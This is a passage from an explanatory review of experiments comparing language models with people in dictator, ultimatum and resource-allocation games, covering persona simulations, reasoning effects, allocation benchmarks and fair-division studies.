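The human experiments were two American dictator games, from 2014 and 2019, in which people knew the recipient's party. They gave members of their own party more than members of the other party, by $0.67 in the 2014 game and $2.40 in the 2019 game. With the 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small, the simulated gaps were $0.72 and $2.38. Two other models also came close, and did so more consistently when Moon and colleagues used life stories than when they used short lists of personal details.

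That is an impressive match for the gap, but the simulation of the 2014 game overstated generosity. Simulated players from both parties gave more than real people did, whichever party the recipient belonged to, with an average of about $3.90 compared with $3.18. These models had no chat training, so it can't be the only reason that models overstate how much people give.

The close match also depended on every part of the method. Without the date and the consistency checks, the simulated gap for 2014 was $0.33. Adding only the date moved it further from the human figure, to $0.14. Moon and colleagues already knew the human results, so a better test would be to settle the whole procedure first and then apply it to an experiment nobody has run yet.

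Moon and colleagues used the simulation to suggest why the gap was larger in 2019 than in 2014. The researchers who ran the 2019 game thought hostility between the parties had grown. But their instructions also differed from those of 2014, and ended with a reminder, in bold, of the recipient's party. Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, instructions and participants. Changing the instructions widened the gap by $1.18, while changing the year widened it by only $0.40. A model may well react more strongly than people to the last line of a prompt, so this doesn't settle the question. Researchers could easily test the explanation by giving both sets of instructions to people in the same year.

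### Simulated sadness

Experiments on people have found that sadness makes dictators more generous. Tak and colleagues tested whether it has the same effect on several open models, including versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They induced emotions either by describing the feeling in the prompt and asking the model to simulate it, or by adding a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity.

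Both methods increased giving in models that reason before answering, but had weaker and less consistent effects in other models. The increase matches the direction seen in people, but a simulation must also match the size of the human effect, and prompts about emotions often produced extreme behavior. In a separate gambling task, even mild fear made a Qwen model refuse every gamble, although frightened people still accept some.

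The models' written reasoning suggests why. After a prompt about fear, a model tended to reason calmly about what a frightened person ought to do. It was applying a theory, such as "frightened people avoid risks", that doesn't specify how often they do so. Changing the models' internal activity produced more moderate shifts, but less reliably. Neither method matched people's responses for every emotion. For instance, angry people recommend less public assistance for those in need, but many of the models recommended more when Tak and colleagues induced anger in them.

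### When does matching the average count as matching people?

Very different groups can have the same average gift. The first two groups here are invented, and the third is Engel's.

| Group | Give nothing | Give exactly half | Give everything | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Everyone gives nothing or half | 44% | 56% | 0% | 28% |
| Engel's dictators | 36% | 17% | 5% | 28% |

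Any of these groups can be used to estimate how much money a thousand dictators will give away in total. The first group is useless for most other purposes because none of its members behaves like a typical dictator.

Simulated players who vary less than people do would be particularly misleading for planning an experiment, which is one of the uses that Horton and colleagues recommend. The number of participants a study needs rises with the square of the standard deviation, which is about 25 percentage points in people. A researcher whose simulated dictators had a standard deviation of 12.5 points would recruit only a quarter of the people required. Simulated people often do vary too little. When Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, it gave the same answer all 100 times for about half of their combinations of price and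 political persona.

The second group has the right average and standard deviation, about 25 points. A researcher could use it to calculate a sensible sample size, but it misrepresents how people give, with three times as many even splits as there should be and nobody who gives a little. Many of Ma's simulated dictators resemble this group. A researcher who wants to know who gives, or why, has to compare the whole distribution.

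Even a perfect match to the human distribution in a single game is weak evidence that a model can stand in for people, because someone who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that produces it. It is much harder to predict how the distribution will change when the recipient, the price of giving or the available options change, particularly if the researchers must choose the prompt before any person has played.

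## How do language models divide money between themselves and another party?

When a language model plays the dictator without an assigned persona, it most often splits the money evenly. But some models keep everything, and several switch between the two when researchers reword the question.

### The first tests

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tested OpenAI's models from the GPT-3 era. They first had each model choose a payoff for itself with nobody else involved, a check that experimenters don't usually need for people. If a model doesn't reliably take more money over less, it gives nothing up by sharing, so its gifts are hard to interpret. The most advanced model, text-davinci-003, passed this check and was also the most generous dictator. It shared with other AI agents at about the same rate as people share with each other, but gave substantially less to the human experimenter or to an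 anonymous charity, whereas people give more to charities than to other participants.

Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 tended to give away half its endowment, which they took as a sign of fairness. Later chat models often give half too, and more consistently. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played 100 times and gave exactly half in 99 of them. Only about 17% of the people in Engel's meta-analysis gave exactly half.

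A model that always answers "half" might not be responding to the rules of the game. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and gave eight of them a second game to check for this. In this "pie game", one player divides the money and the other chooses which share to take. A selfish divider should split it evenly, because the other player will take the larger share.

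All eight models divided the pie roughly evenly. Most of them tended to divide money evenly anyway, so this is little evidence that they responded to the rules of the game. But Google's Gemma 3 offered half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, so its offers evidently depended on the rules.

### What lies behind an even split?

Cook and colleagues used an unusual version of the dictator game in which the recipient could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot. Rejecting an offer therefore hurt only the recipient, so a selfish dictator would still offer nothing. Most of the models made many offers close to half, but Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick made offers at or near zero.

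To measure how much the models disliked inequality, Cook and colleagues used Fehr and Schmidt's formula to value each possible offer. They assumed that a model chooses an offer with a probability proportional to

exp(value ÷ λ)

where λ (lambda) measures how random the choices are. Cook and colleagues swap the names of α and β, but here β keeps its usual meaning of how much a player minds being ahead. Converted from the logarithms in which they report it, β lies between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models. For Llama 4 Maverick it is 0.17. They could not estimate it for Gemma 3, which always offered nothing. The pooled human estimate from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.33.

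These numbers are unusual, because Fehr and Schmidt ruled out any β of 1 or more. But a β below 1 could produce the same choices, because the formula has three unknowns (α, β and λ) and the choices depend on only two ratios of them. Raising the offer by one unit changes the exponent by (2β − 1) ÷ λ when the dictator is ahead, and by −(1 + 2α) ÷ λ when the dictator is behind.

For example, a player with β = 1.5, α = 2 and λ = 0.3 would choose every offer with the same probability as one with β = 0.7, α = 0 and λ = 0.06. A model whose offers cluster at half does act like someone with a β above 1/2, which is already well above the human average, but its choices can't show how far above.

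Some of the models may have confused the game with an ultimatum game. Microsoft's Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%, although a rejection would have left it with more money. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it explained that it was betting the other player would accept a tiny amount. Part of the models' apparent dislike of inequality could therefore be misplaced caution about rejection.

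A transfer multiplier gives much better evidence about the motive, because it makes a "half" rule, inequality aversion and altruism lead to different gifts. Dodivers and Rafai repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment with a range of multipliers in *Uncovering the fairness of AI* (2025). They concluded that GPT-3.5 was following a "half" rule, and that altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than inequality aversion did.

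Two models from the same company made the same even split but followed different patterns, and neither pattern was the fairness that Brookins and DeBacker had inferred. Cook and colleagues' models may follow other patterns. Every dollar those models gave was worth a dollar to the recipient, so their choices can't rule out a simple rule of giving half.

### Does reasoning make models less generous?

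Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, running 100 trials with each model. In each pair, one model reasons at length before answering and the other doesn't. The table shows the average share given in the dictator game.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 47.3% | 29.7% |
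| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The reasoning model gave less than the other model in every pair, but the pattern of giving differed between reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 of 100 trials, and its average and standard deviation are exactly what they would be if it gave half in the other 84. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave close to its average of 27.6%. People gave a similar average, 28%, but their gifts varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points compared with R1's 4.

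In most of these pairs, the two models had different training, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The comparison with Claude is cleaner, because Li and Shirado tested one model with its extended thinking turned off and on. They also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned in a public goods game, where four players each decide whether to keep their money or put it in a pot that is doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and 33% when it worked through 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step included "ensure self-interest", which is close to an instruction to keep the money.

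Li and Shirado compare this to a disputed theory that people cooperate intuitively and become more selfish when they deliberate. They argue that reasoning models lack social intelligence because groups of them earn less in public goods games. This argument doesn't apply to the dictator game, where a smaller gift leaves the recipient with less but doesn't change the total.

Cook and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on how the instructions are worded. When the instructions addressed the model directly, Phi 4 offered about 54% and a version further trained in reasoning offered 36%. When the instructions described a two-player game and told the model to act as one of the players, both offered about 45%. Asking a model to give a rationale with its answer changed offers by at most 6 percentage points. A short rationale may involve too little reasoning to affect offers,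 or the gap between the two versions may come from how developers train reasoning models.

### The part the model plays

Cook and colleagues also varied the model's role. In one version, the model divided a pot between itself and the user. In another, it played "Player A" against "Player B". In a third, it only advised Player A. The table shows the offers that their regressions imply when the model doesn't have to explain itself.

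| Model | Divides with the user | Plays Player A | Advises Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral Small 3.1 seems fair-minded in the middle column but ruthless in the last. This may be because developers train models to help whoever asks for advice, and the most helpful financial advice to a dictator is to keep the money. But helpfulness to the user can't explain the first two columns, because both Mistral Small models gave less to the user than to an imaginary Player B.

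Hiding the social setting had an even stronger effect on some models. Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trading problem. A trader can offer a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's payoffs are the same as in their dictator game, and both Llama 4 models chose a discount of zero. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly because it kept them from recalling research on dictator and ultimatum games. But this is weak evidence that a model's fairness is superficial, because people would also see little reason to give an institutional buyer a discount, and a human trader who offered none might still share $10 with a stranger.

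Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues gave seven of the models 60 invented American characters, with details such as age, job and home town. Differences between the characters accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in each of the other models. Those models mostly kept to a fairly equal division and justified it in the character's voice. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, offered 45% and described this as a practical balance between fairness and risk.

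Researchers can also change a model's choices without changing the prompt. Cook and colleagues recorded the internal activity of several models on pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" in one and "fair and equitable" in the other. They then added multiples of the difference in activity between the paired prompts to the model's activity while it played. Offers moved towards zero when the adjustment was towards "rational" and towards half when it was towards "fair". At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers. They had built the adjustment from the currency problem, but it also worked in the ordinary game, which suggests that the models represent the two situations in a related way. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also investigates the internal causes of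 such choices.

### Why do studies of the same model disagree?

DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% of the money in Li and Shirado's experiment but practically nothing in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), which tested ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Polachek and his colleagues adapted their instructions from a 2011 ultimatum experiment in Indian villages, whose designers wanted to draw out low offers. In the dictator game, they therefore told the models that they would earn the most by giving the receiver as little as possible.

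The table shows the average share given in the dictator game. Most of the figures come from 300 answers, half of them from prompts in which the model already had 493 rupees.

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 46% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25% | 47% | 31% | 45% | 25% |
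| GPT-5 | 46% | 39% | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 23% | 25% | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 21% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 14% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Polachek and colleagues call two of these models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 in their text, but the version codes they list are for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5, the newest model here, dates from November 2025 and is about a year old.

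The hint about earning the most is the most likely reason for R1's zeros. It would also explain why GPT-3.5 gave 6 to 21% here, although Brookins and DeBacker found that it tended to give half. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave close to half despite the hint. A model's default answer is therefore separate from how easily instructions change it, and measuring both requires more than one set of instructions.

In one example from an ultimatum game with a similar hint, R1's written reasoning alternates between offering 1 rupee out of 20 and offering 5 or more, and at one point raises the possibility that "the answer expected here is 1". Human participants also try to guess what an experimenter wants, but few write down their reasoning.

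An even smaller change to the prompt had large effects in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues began their prompt by telling the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version, they repeated this instruction near the end, leaving the money and the other player unchanged. The repetition raised the average offer by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Opus 4.5, and lowered it by 7 for Sonnet 4.5.

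The size of the stakes also affects how much models give, but often in ways that make little economic sense. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees in every trial, but exactly a fifth of 2,000. A person might become more or less generous as the sum grows, but it's hard to think of a preference that would produce this pattern. Perhaps the model treats certain numbers differently because of where they appear in its training text.

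Cook and colleagues, however, found that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. They tested other models, so both results may be right. They also tested for the effect by fitting a straight line, which would largely miss a pattern like Sonnet 4.5's, where the share falls and then rises.

### When the recipient can refuse

In an ultimatum game, unlike a dictator game, the recipient can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. A player who offers more in the ultimatum game is presumably responding to that risk. Polachek and colleagues found that only five of the ten models they tested did this: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and, at all but the highest stake, GPT-3.5. The other five generally offered less when the recipient could refuse. GPT-4, for example, gave about 49% in the dictator game but offered 17 to 32% in the ultimatum game.

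Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five models fail to distinguish between the two games, but the instructions could also explain the results. The ultimatum game instructions add a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the minimum. A model that follows this argument has no reason to expect refusal, and is pushed much more strongly towards a low offer than in the dictator game. The villagers in the original experiment had read the same argument and offered only 24% at the lowest stake and 12% at 20,000 rupees, while proposers elsewhere typically offer 40 to 50%. Leaving the argument out would better test whether a model understands the threat of refusal.

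### Are models more generous than people?

Shenkman, Parshakov and Matkin of HSE University in Perm compared ten American, Chinese and Russian models with human players in *Comparative analysis of large language models and human behavior in the Dictator Game* (2026). Rambler, a Russian news site, reports that the models gave 41 to 68% more than people. People give about 28 to 30% of the endowment, which implies that the models gave roughly 40 to 50%. When dictators could also take money from the other player, the models did so 29% less often than people and took smaller amounts.

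The size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on which human experiment is used for comparison. In a companion study, *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Grok-4, Qwen3 and two Russian models, YandexGPT 5 Pro and Gigachat 2 Max, divide $10 while playing male and female characters. The male characters gave $3.57 on average and the female characters gave $4.18. In a 1998 experiment by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, men gave an average of $0.82 and women gave $1.60.

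In this comparison, the models gave two to four times as much as people, partly because Eckel and Grossman used a double-blind game, in which people give unusually little. The same models gave only about 8 to 14 percentage points more than the usual human average of 28%. They roughly reproduced the gender gap, which was 61 cents for the models and 78 cents for people.

The two studies from Perm also rank the models differently. Qwen was among the most generous models in the first study and among the least generous in the second. Grok was among the closest to people in the first, while Grok-4 was one of the two most generous in the second. The teams overlap, so the differences are probably due to different model versions or prompts. Neither study is enough to conclude that one company's models are more generous than another's.

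Both studies found that models gave more when their explanations mentioned fairness or equality and less when they mentioned rationality. This is a correlation between two parts of the same answer, and it doesn't show which part influenced the other. A model could write about fairness because it is about to give half.

### Offers to people and to other AI systems

Text-davinci-003 gave more to other AI agents than to a person. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six newer models for a similar difference, but used an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing. A large offer may therefore be generous or only meant to avoid rejection. The models divided sums from $10 to $10,000 with a person or another AI system, acting either for themselves or as advisers to a human user.

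Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the money for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in the stakes lowered Llama 3.2's offer by about 13 percentage points. Three other models also offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, while Gemma 3 offered a larger one and GPT-5 mini's offer hardly changed.

When playing for themselves, four of the six models offered more to a person than to an AI system, while Gemma 3 and the larger Llama 3.3 offered more to the AI system. The four models may favour people, but a model would also offer people more if it had learned that they often reject low offers and predicted that an AI system would accept any offer.

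Llama 3.3's offers vary the most with the situation. The table shows its approximate offers when dividing $10, according to Araujo and Uhlig's regression.

| | Responder is an AI system | Responder is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 plays for itself | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 advises a person | 10% | 25% |

A proposer who offers everything has no reason to worry about refusal, because it gets nothing either way. The model may have made this offer partly because it misread the answer form, which had one field for the amount to keep and another for the amount to "distribute". It had just been told that it had $10 "to distribute", so it could have entered the full sum in the second field without meaning to give it all away.

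Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that offers of more than half came from training that makes models too polite. In the abstract of a revised version, they instead attribute these offers to the risk that the other player will refuse. If that is right, the models greatly overestimate that risk, since people rarely turn down an even split.

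## How do language models divide resources among others?

A language model has no use for money, so researchers who make it the dictator have to ask it to act as if it did. They don't need to do this when the model is a third-party allocator, because the division doesn't affect its own payoff. Third-party allocation is also closer to how organisations might use language models, for instance to divide work, aid or appointments among people. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task allocation* (2026), for example, has language models decide whether to give a task to a human worker, and measures how much weight they give to accuracy and to the worker's experience.

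An allocator who has nothing to gain has to choose a principle for dividing the resource, and reasonable principles conflict. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of language models in healthcare, lists several that ethicists apply to scarce treatments, including doing the most good, treating everyone equally and putting the worst-off first. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients, the first principle might favour the younger patient, the second a coin toss, and the third the patient closer to death.

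### The luck-and-merit task

The most direct comparison with people would use the task in which most human allocators let workers keep more of a bonus earned by better performance than of one won in a lottery. Paoli (2026) registered such a test in August in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*. Six hundred workers each do a task and are then paired at random, and one member of each pair gets an extra $4, either for better performance or by a random draw. Three hundred people and 300 AI agents then act as third-party allocators. Each considers one pair where the $4 was earned and one where it was drawn at random, and decides whether to leave the money with the worker who received it or split it evenly.

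Almås and colleagues showed each allocator only one version, but here each allocator makes two choices, which directly reveal whether its view is egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian. If the 300 agents are all runs of one model, their choices will mostly show how consistent that model is, not how widely AI systems differ.

The registration includes the trial's plan but not the agents' choices, and the trial is due to run until March 2027. In a completed first study, people who reviewed such divisions were no more likely to overrule an AI system's decision than a person's.

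### A mayor with twelve workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models on a longer job. They told each model that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to a team of twelve. The team members were smaller language models, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each round went as follows:

1. The mayor saw a task, such as a maths problem or a question that required research, and chose a member to do it.
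2. The member answered and earned a commission, whether or not the answer was right.
3. The mayor saw each member's record so far, along with measures of the team's productivity and inequality.
4. If the answer was wrong, the mayor could give the same task to someone else. Otherwise, the next task began.

Shi and colleagues used 63 sequences of 50 tasks, each taking about 100 rounds because of repeated attempts. They grouped the tasks so that the same members did well throughout a sequence. A mayor who wanted the best results would therefore keep choosing the same few members, while one who wanted equality would spread the work around.

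They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. It compares everyone's number of tasks with everyone else's:

Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs, counting each pair twice ÷ (2 × n² × mean)

where n is the number of members. Suppose three members have done 6, 3 and 1 tasks. The differences are 3, 5 and 2, which add up to 10, or 20 when each pair counts twice. The mean is 10/3, so the bottom of the fraction is 2 × 9 × 10/3 = 60, and the Gini coefficient is 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33. It is 0 when everyone has done the same number of tasks. With twelve members, it reaches 0.92 when one of them does everything.

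Their measure of efficiency was return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the computing. This is different from the total paid to the recipients, which is what efficiency means in most of the human experiments. The overall score is

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

The table shows some of the results, along with those of three simple rules that don't use a language model. One gives each task to whoever has had the fewest, one picks from the few members with the best returns so far, and one picks at random.

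| Allocator | Score | 1 − Gini | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks first | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: best returns so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th) | 28.06 | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 27.98 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| Rule: random | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 24.20 | 0.525 | 48.20 |
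| Grok-4 (16th) | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |

All the models date from March to September 2025. Their ranking was only loosely related to how highly users rate them in conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared first place on a popular leaderboard of chat models, ranked 13th and 19th here.

The order at the top depends on how the scores are calculated. Shi and colleagues presumably calculated a score for each sequence and then averaged, since the scores are not exact products of the other two columns. Multiplying the averages instead would put Claude Sonnet 4 first, with 33.8 to DeepSeek-V3's 32.0.

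Comparing the models with the simple rules is more informative than ranking them against each other. Choosing at random outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the other two rules in the table outscored all 20. A high score therefore requires very little judgment.

### Are the models utilitarian?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", meaning that they sacrifice equality for output. The models' allocations were indeed less equal than random assignment, with an average Gini coefficient of about 0.50 compared with 0.18.

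The models got little output in exchange, though. Their average return was 54, compared with 34 for random assignment and 122 for the rule that picks the members with the best returns. That rule uses only figures that the mayor sees every round, so the models could have followed it. Even the most productive model, Hunyuan-TurboS, got little more than half of that rule's return. Grok-4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both equality and returns, so it can hardly be said to have traded one for the other.

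The mayor's starting information may explain part of this. Before the first task, each model saw the members' scores on standard ability tests, but not what they cost. Grok-4's assignments correlated at 0.88 with these scores and only 0.26 with the members' actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Larger members tend to score better on tests but also cost more to run, so a mayor who trusts the scores will get poor returns. It might still get many correct answers, a sensible aim for someone who doesn't care about computing costs. But the initial scores can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-High came last even though its assignments followed actual returns almost as closely as DeepSeek-V3's did (0.74).

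"Utilitarian" is also an odd word for an allocator who maximises returns in this game. A utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare, but the members' benefit is their commission, which they earn even when they fail. Giving a task to a better worker produces more for the town but pays the workers no more in total. In Engelmann and Strobel's experiments, by contrast, the efficient option gave the recipients more money. A mayor who gives more work to people who do it well could equally be a meritocrat, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

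The models were instructed to assign work "fairly and efficiently" and received feedback on both measures after every assignment. The benchmark therefore tests how they balance two goals set by someone else, not what they do by default.

### Shorter explanations and threats

Shi and colleagues also limited nine of the models to a one-sentence explanation of each choice. Inequality rose in eight of the nine, but returns rose in only five, and barely in two of those. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while its return fell by a third. Shi and colleagues nevertheless report that the limit made the models more utilitarian, on the grounds that inequality and returns both rose. Limiting the explanation may also leave the reasoning unchanged, since OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, produced as much text as before.

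In another test, researchers added a sentence or two to the instructions for ten models, the top five and the bottom five. In one version they threatened the mayor with dismissal for being unfair, and in another they promised that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. Each of these raised 1 − Gini by 0.08 on average and lowered returns by 6 to 7 points. Two gentler versions, which appealed to justice and to the team's shared values, raised 1 − Gini by only 0.02 to 0.03.

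Shi and colleagues infer that models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both began with a direct order, "You must be fair", and the gentler versions did not, so the models may have been following the order. A fairer comparison would give the order without any consequence. These additions also make the mayor's job depend on the division, which gives the mayor a personal stake in it, so the model is no longer a third-party allocator.

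### What the benchmark keeps from the human game

In its basic form, the benchmark keeps the allocator's neutrality and the conflict between equality and efficiency, but drops most other features of the human experiments. The recipients are programs that gain nothing from being given a task, so an unequal division deprives nobody. A human allocator usually makes one decision with all the facts provided, while the benchmark's mayor has to learn over about 100 rounds who is worth hiring. A poor result in the benchmark can therefore come from bad values or bad learning, while in the human experiments it can come only from bad values.

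Shi and colleagues' benchmark is also only loosely connected to the earlier research. They present it as based on the third-party allocation game, but the works they cite for the game are two studies of the dictator game and a 2001 article by Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal on how communities monitor shared resources. They also did not test people in the mayor's role, so nobody knows whether a person would share the work more equally than the models did.

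### Dividing things that people value differently

Money is worth the same to everyone in these games, so equal shares are easy to recognise. An inheritance or a set of work shifts is harder to divide because people want different things. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared models with people on such problems.

In one example, an allocator divides three goods, here labeled a clock, a lamp and a rug, between two people, here called Ana and Ben. Ana values the clock at 45, the lamp at 20 and the rug at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The allocator can also leave goods unassigned.

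| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana and to Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Lamp | 45 and 40 | Neither envies the other |
| Rug | Clock | 35 and 35 | Both are equally well off |
| Clock | Lamp and rug | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person has as much as possible |
| Clock and rug | Lamp | 80 and 40 | The total is as large as possible |

A division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. The first division is envy-free because Ana values the clock more than the lamp and Ben values the lamp more. The last one isn't, because Ben values his lamp at 40 and Ana's clock and rug together at 60. An equal division can also leave someone envious. In the second division, both shares are worth 35 to their owners, but Ana would rather have Ben's clock, which she values at 45.

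Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to propose the fairest division in ten problems from a questionnaire that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in 2007. Each model answered each problem 100 times. People often chose equality even when it wasted something or left someone envious, but the models rarely did. In one problem, about a third of people chose the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers and the other models never chose it.

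Another problem involved dividing three goods and five units of money among three people. If each person gets one suitable good, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45, so giving all the money to the second person makes the shares equal. The third person is then slightly envious of the first, and giving the third person the money instead would remove the envy. Among human participants, 55% chose the equal division and 13% chose to remove the envy. GPT-4o gave the equal division in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2% and the other two models never. Gemini removed the envy in 4% of its answers, and the other three models never did.

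### Unwilling or unable?

These results may reflect a failure to find equal divisions rather than indifference to inequality. Hosseini and Khanna tested this by giving the models a short list of divisions to choose from, mostly taken from the most popular human answers. With the list, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it.

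So GPT-4o and Claude seem to consider equal divisions fair when they see them, but fail to work them out. Two other findings support this. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in about 17% of its answers and the other models hardly ever did. The models' explanations also show that they often assigned goods one at a time, giving each to someone who valued it highly. This method quickly reaches a large total value, and with few goods it often leaves nobody envious, but it produces equal shares only by luck.

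The list suggests that Gemini and Llama really do divide resources differently from people. In all five problems, Gemini's most frequent choice was the division with the largest total, even when that left people with very unequal shares.

### What models do when told to be fair

Results from only ten hand-made problems could depend on the details of those problems. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) generated many thousands of problems at random, typically with 5 people and 15 goods. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the goods "fairly", without defining the word.

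An envy-free division often doesn't exist when goods can't be split, so Cookson and colleagues used a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one good. It allows one person to envy another's share only if removing a single good from that share would end the envy. The last division in Ana and Ben's table meets this standard because Ana's share without the clock would be worth only 25 to Ben.

A division that meets the standard scores 100%. A score of 35% means that someone values their own share at only 35% of what they think another person's share is worth, even after the good they most want is removed from that other share. The table compares the models with a method that multiplies together the values people place on their own shares and picks the division with the largest product. The website Spliddit.org used this method to divide goods for its visitors.

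| | Envy score | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Largest product | 100% | 86% |

The models reached a total value 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the product method, but their allocations caused much more envy. The gap was widest when some people valued everything more than others did. Giving those people nearly everything then produces the largest total, and the models shifted their allocations toward this. The results were similar whether the goods were heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams.

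This seems to contradict Hosseini and Khanna, who found that the same models produced envy-free divisions fairly often. Both results could occur if the models give each good to whoever values it most. With three people and three goods, everyone may well get their favourite, but with 15 goods, someone who values everything highly gets most of them.

Cookson and colleagues also told the models to return only the division, with no reasoning, which favours a method that works through the goods one by one. They raise the possibility that the models' choices reflect what is easy to compute, but one of their tests suggests that this isn't the full explanation. When they asked for envy-freeness up to one good by name and defined it, the divisions became fairer but still got worse as people's values diverged. When they posed the same requirement as a mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness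 or of sharing goods, the divisions by GPT-4o and Gemini no longer got worse, though Claude still favoured total value. GPT-4o and Gemini could evidently do better than they did when the prompt included the word "fair".

Someone who wants a particular kind of fairness from these models should therefore specify it as a formula, without using the word "fairness". But an ordinary algorithm, such as Spliddit's, would apply the formula more reliably. Cookson and colleagues see more promise in using a language model to interpret people's circumstances and wishes, then letting an algorithm divide the goods.

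### Do newer models judge fairness as people do?

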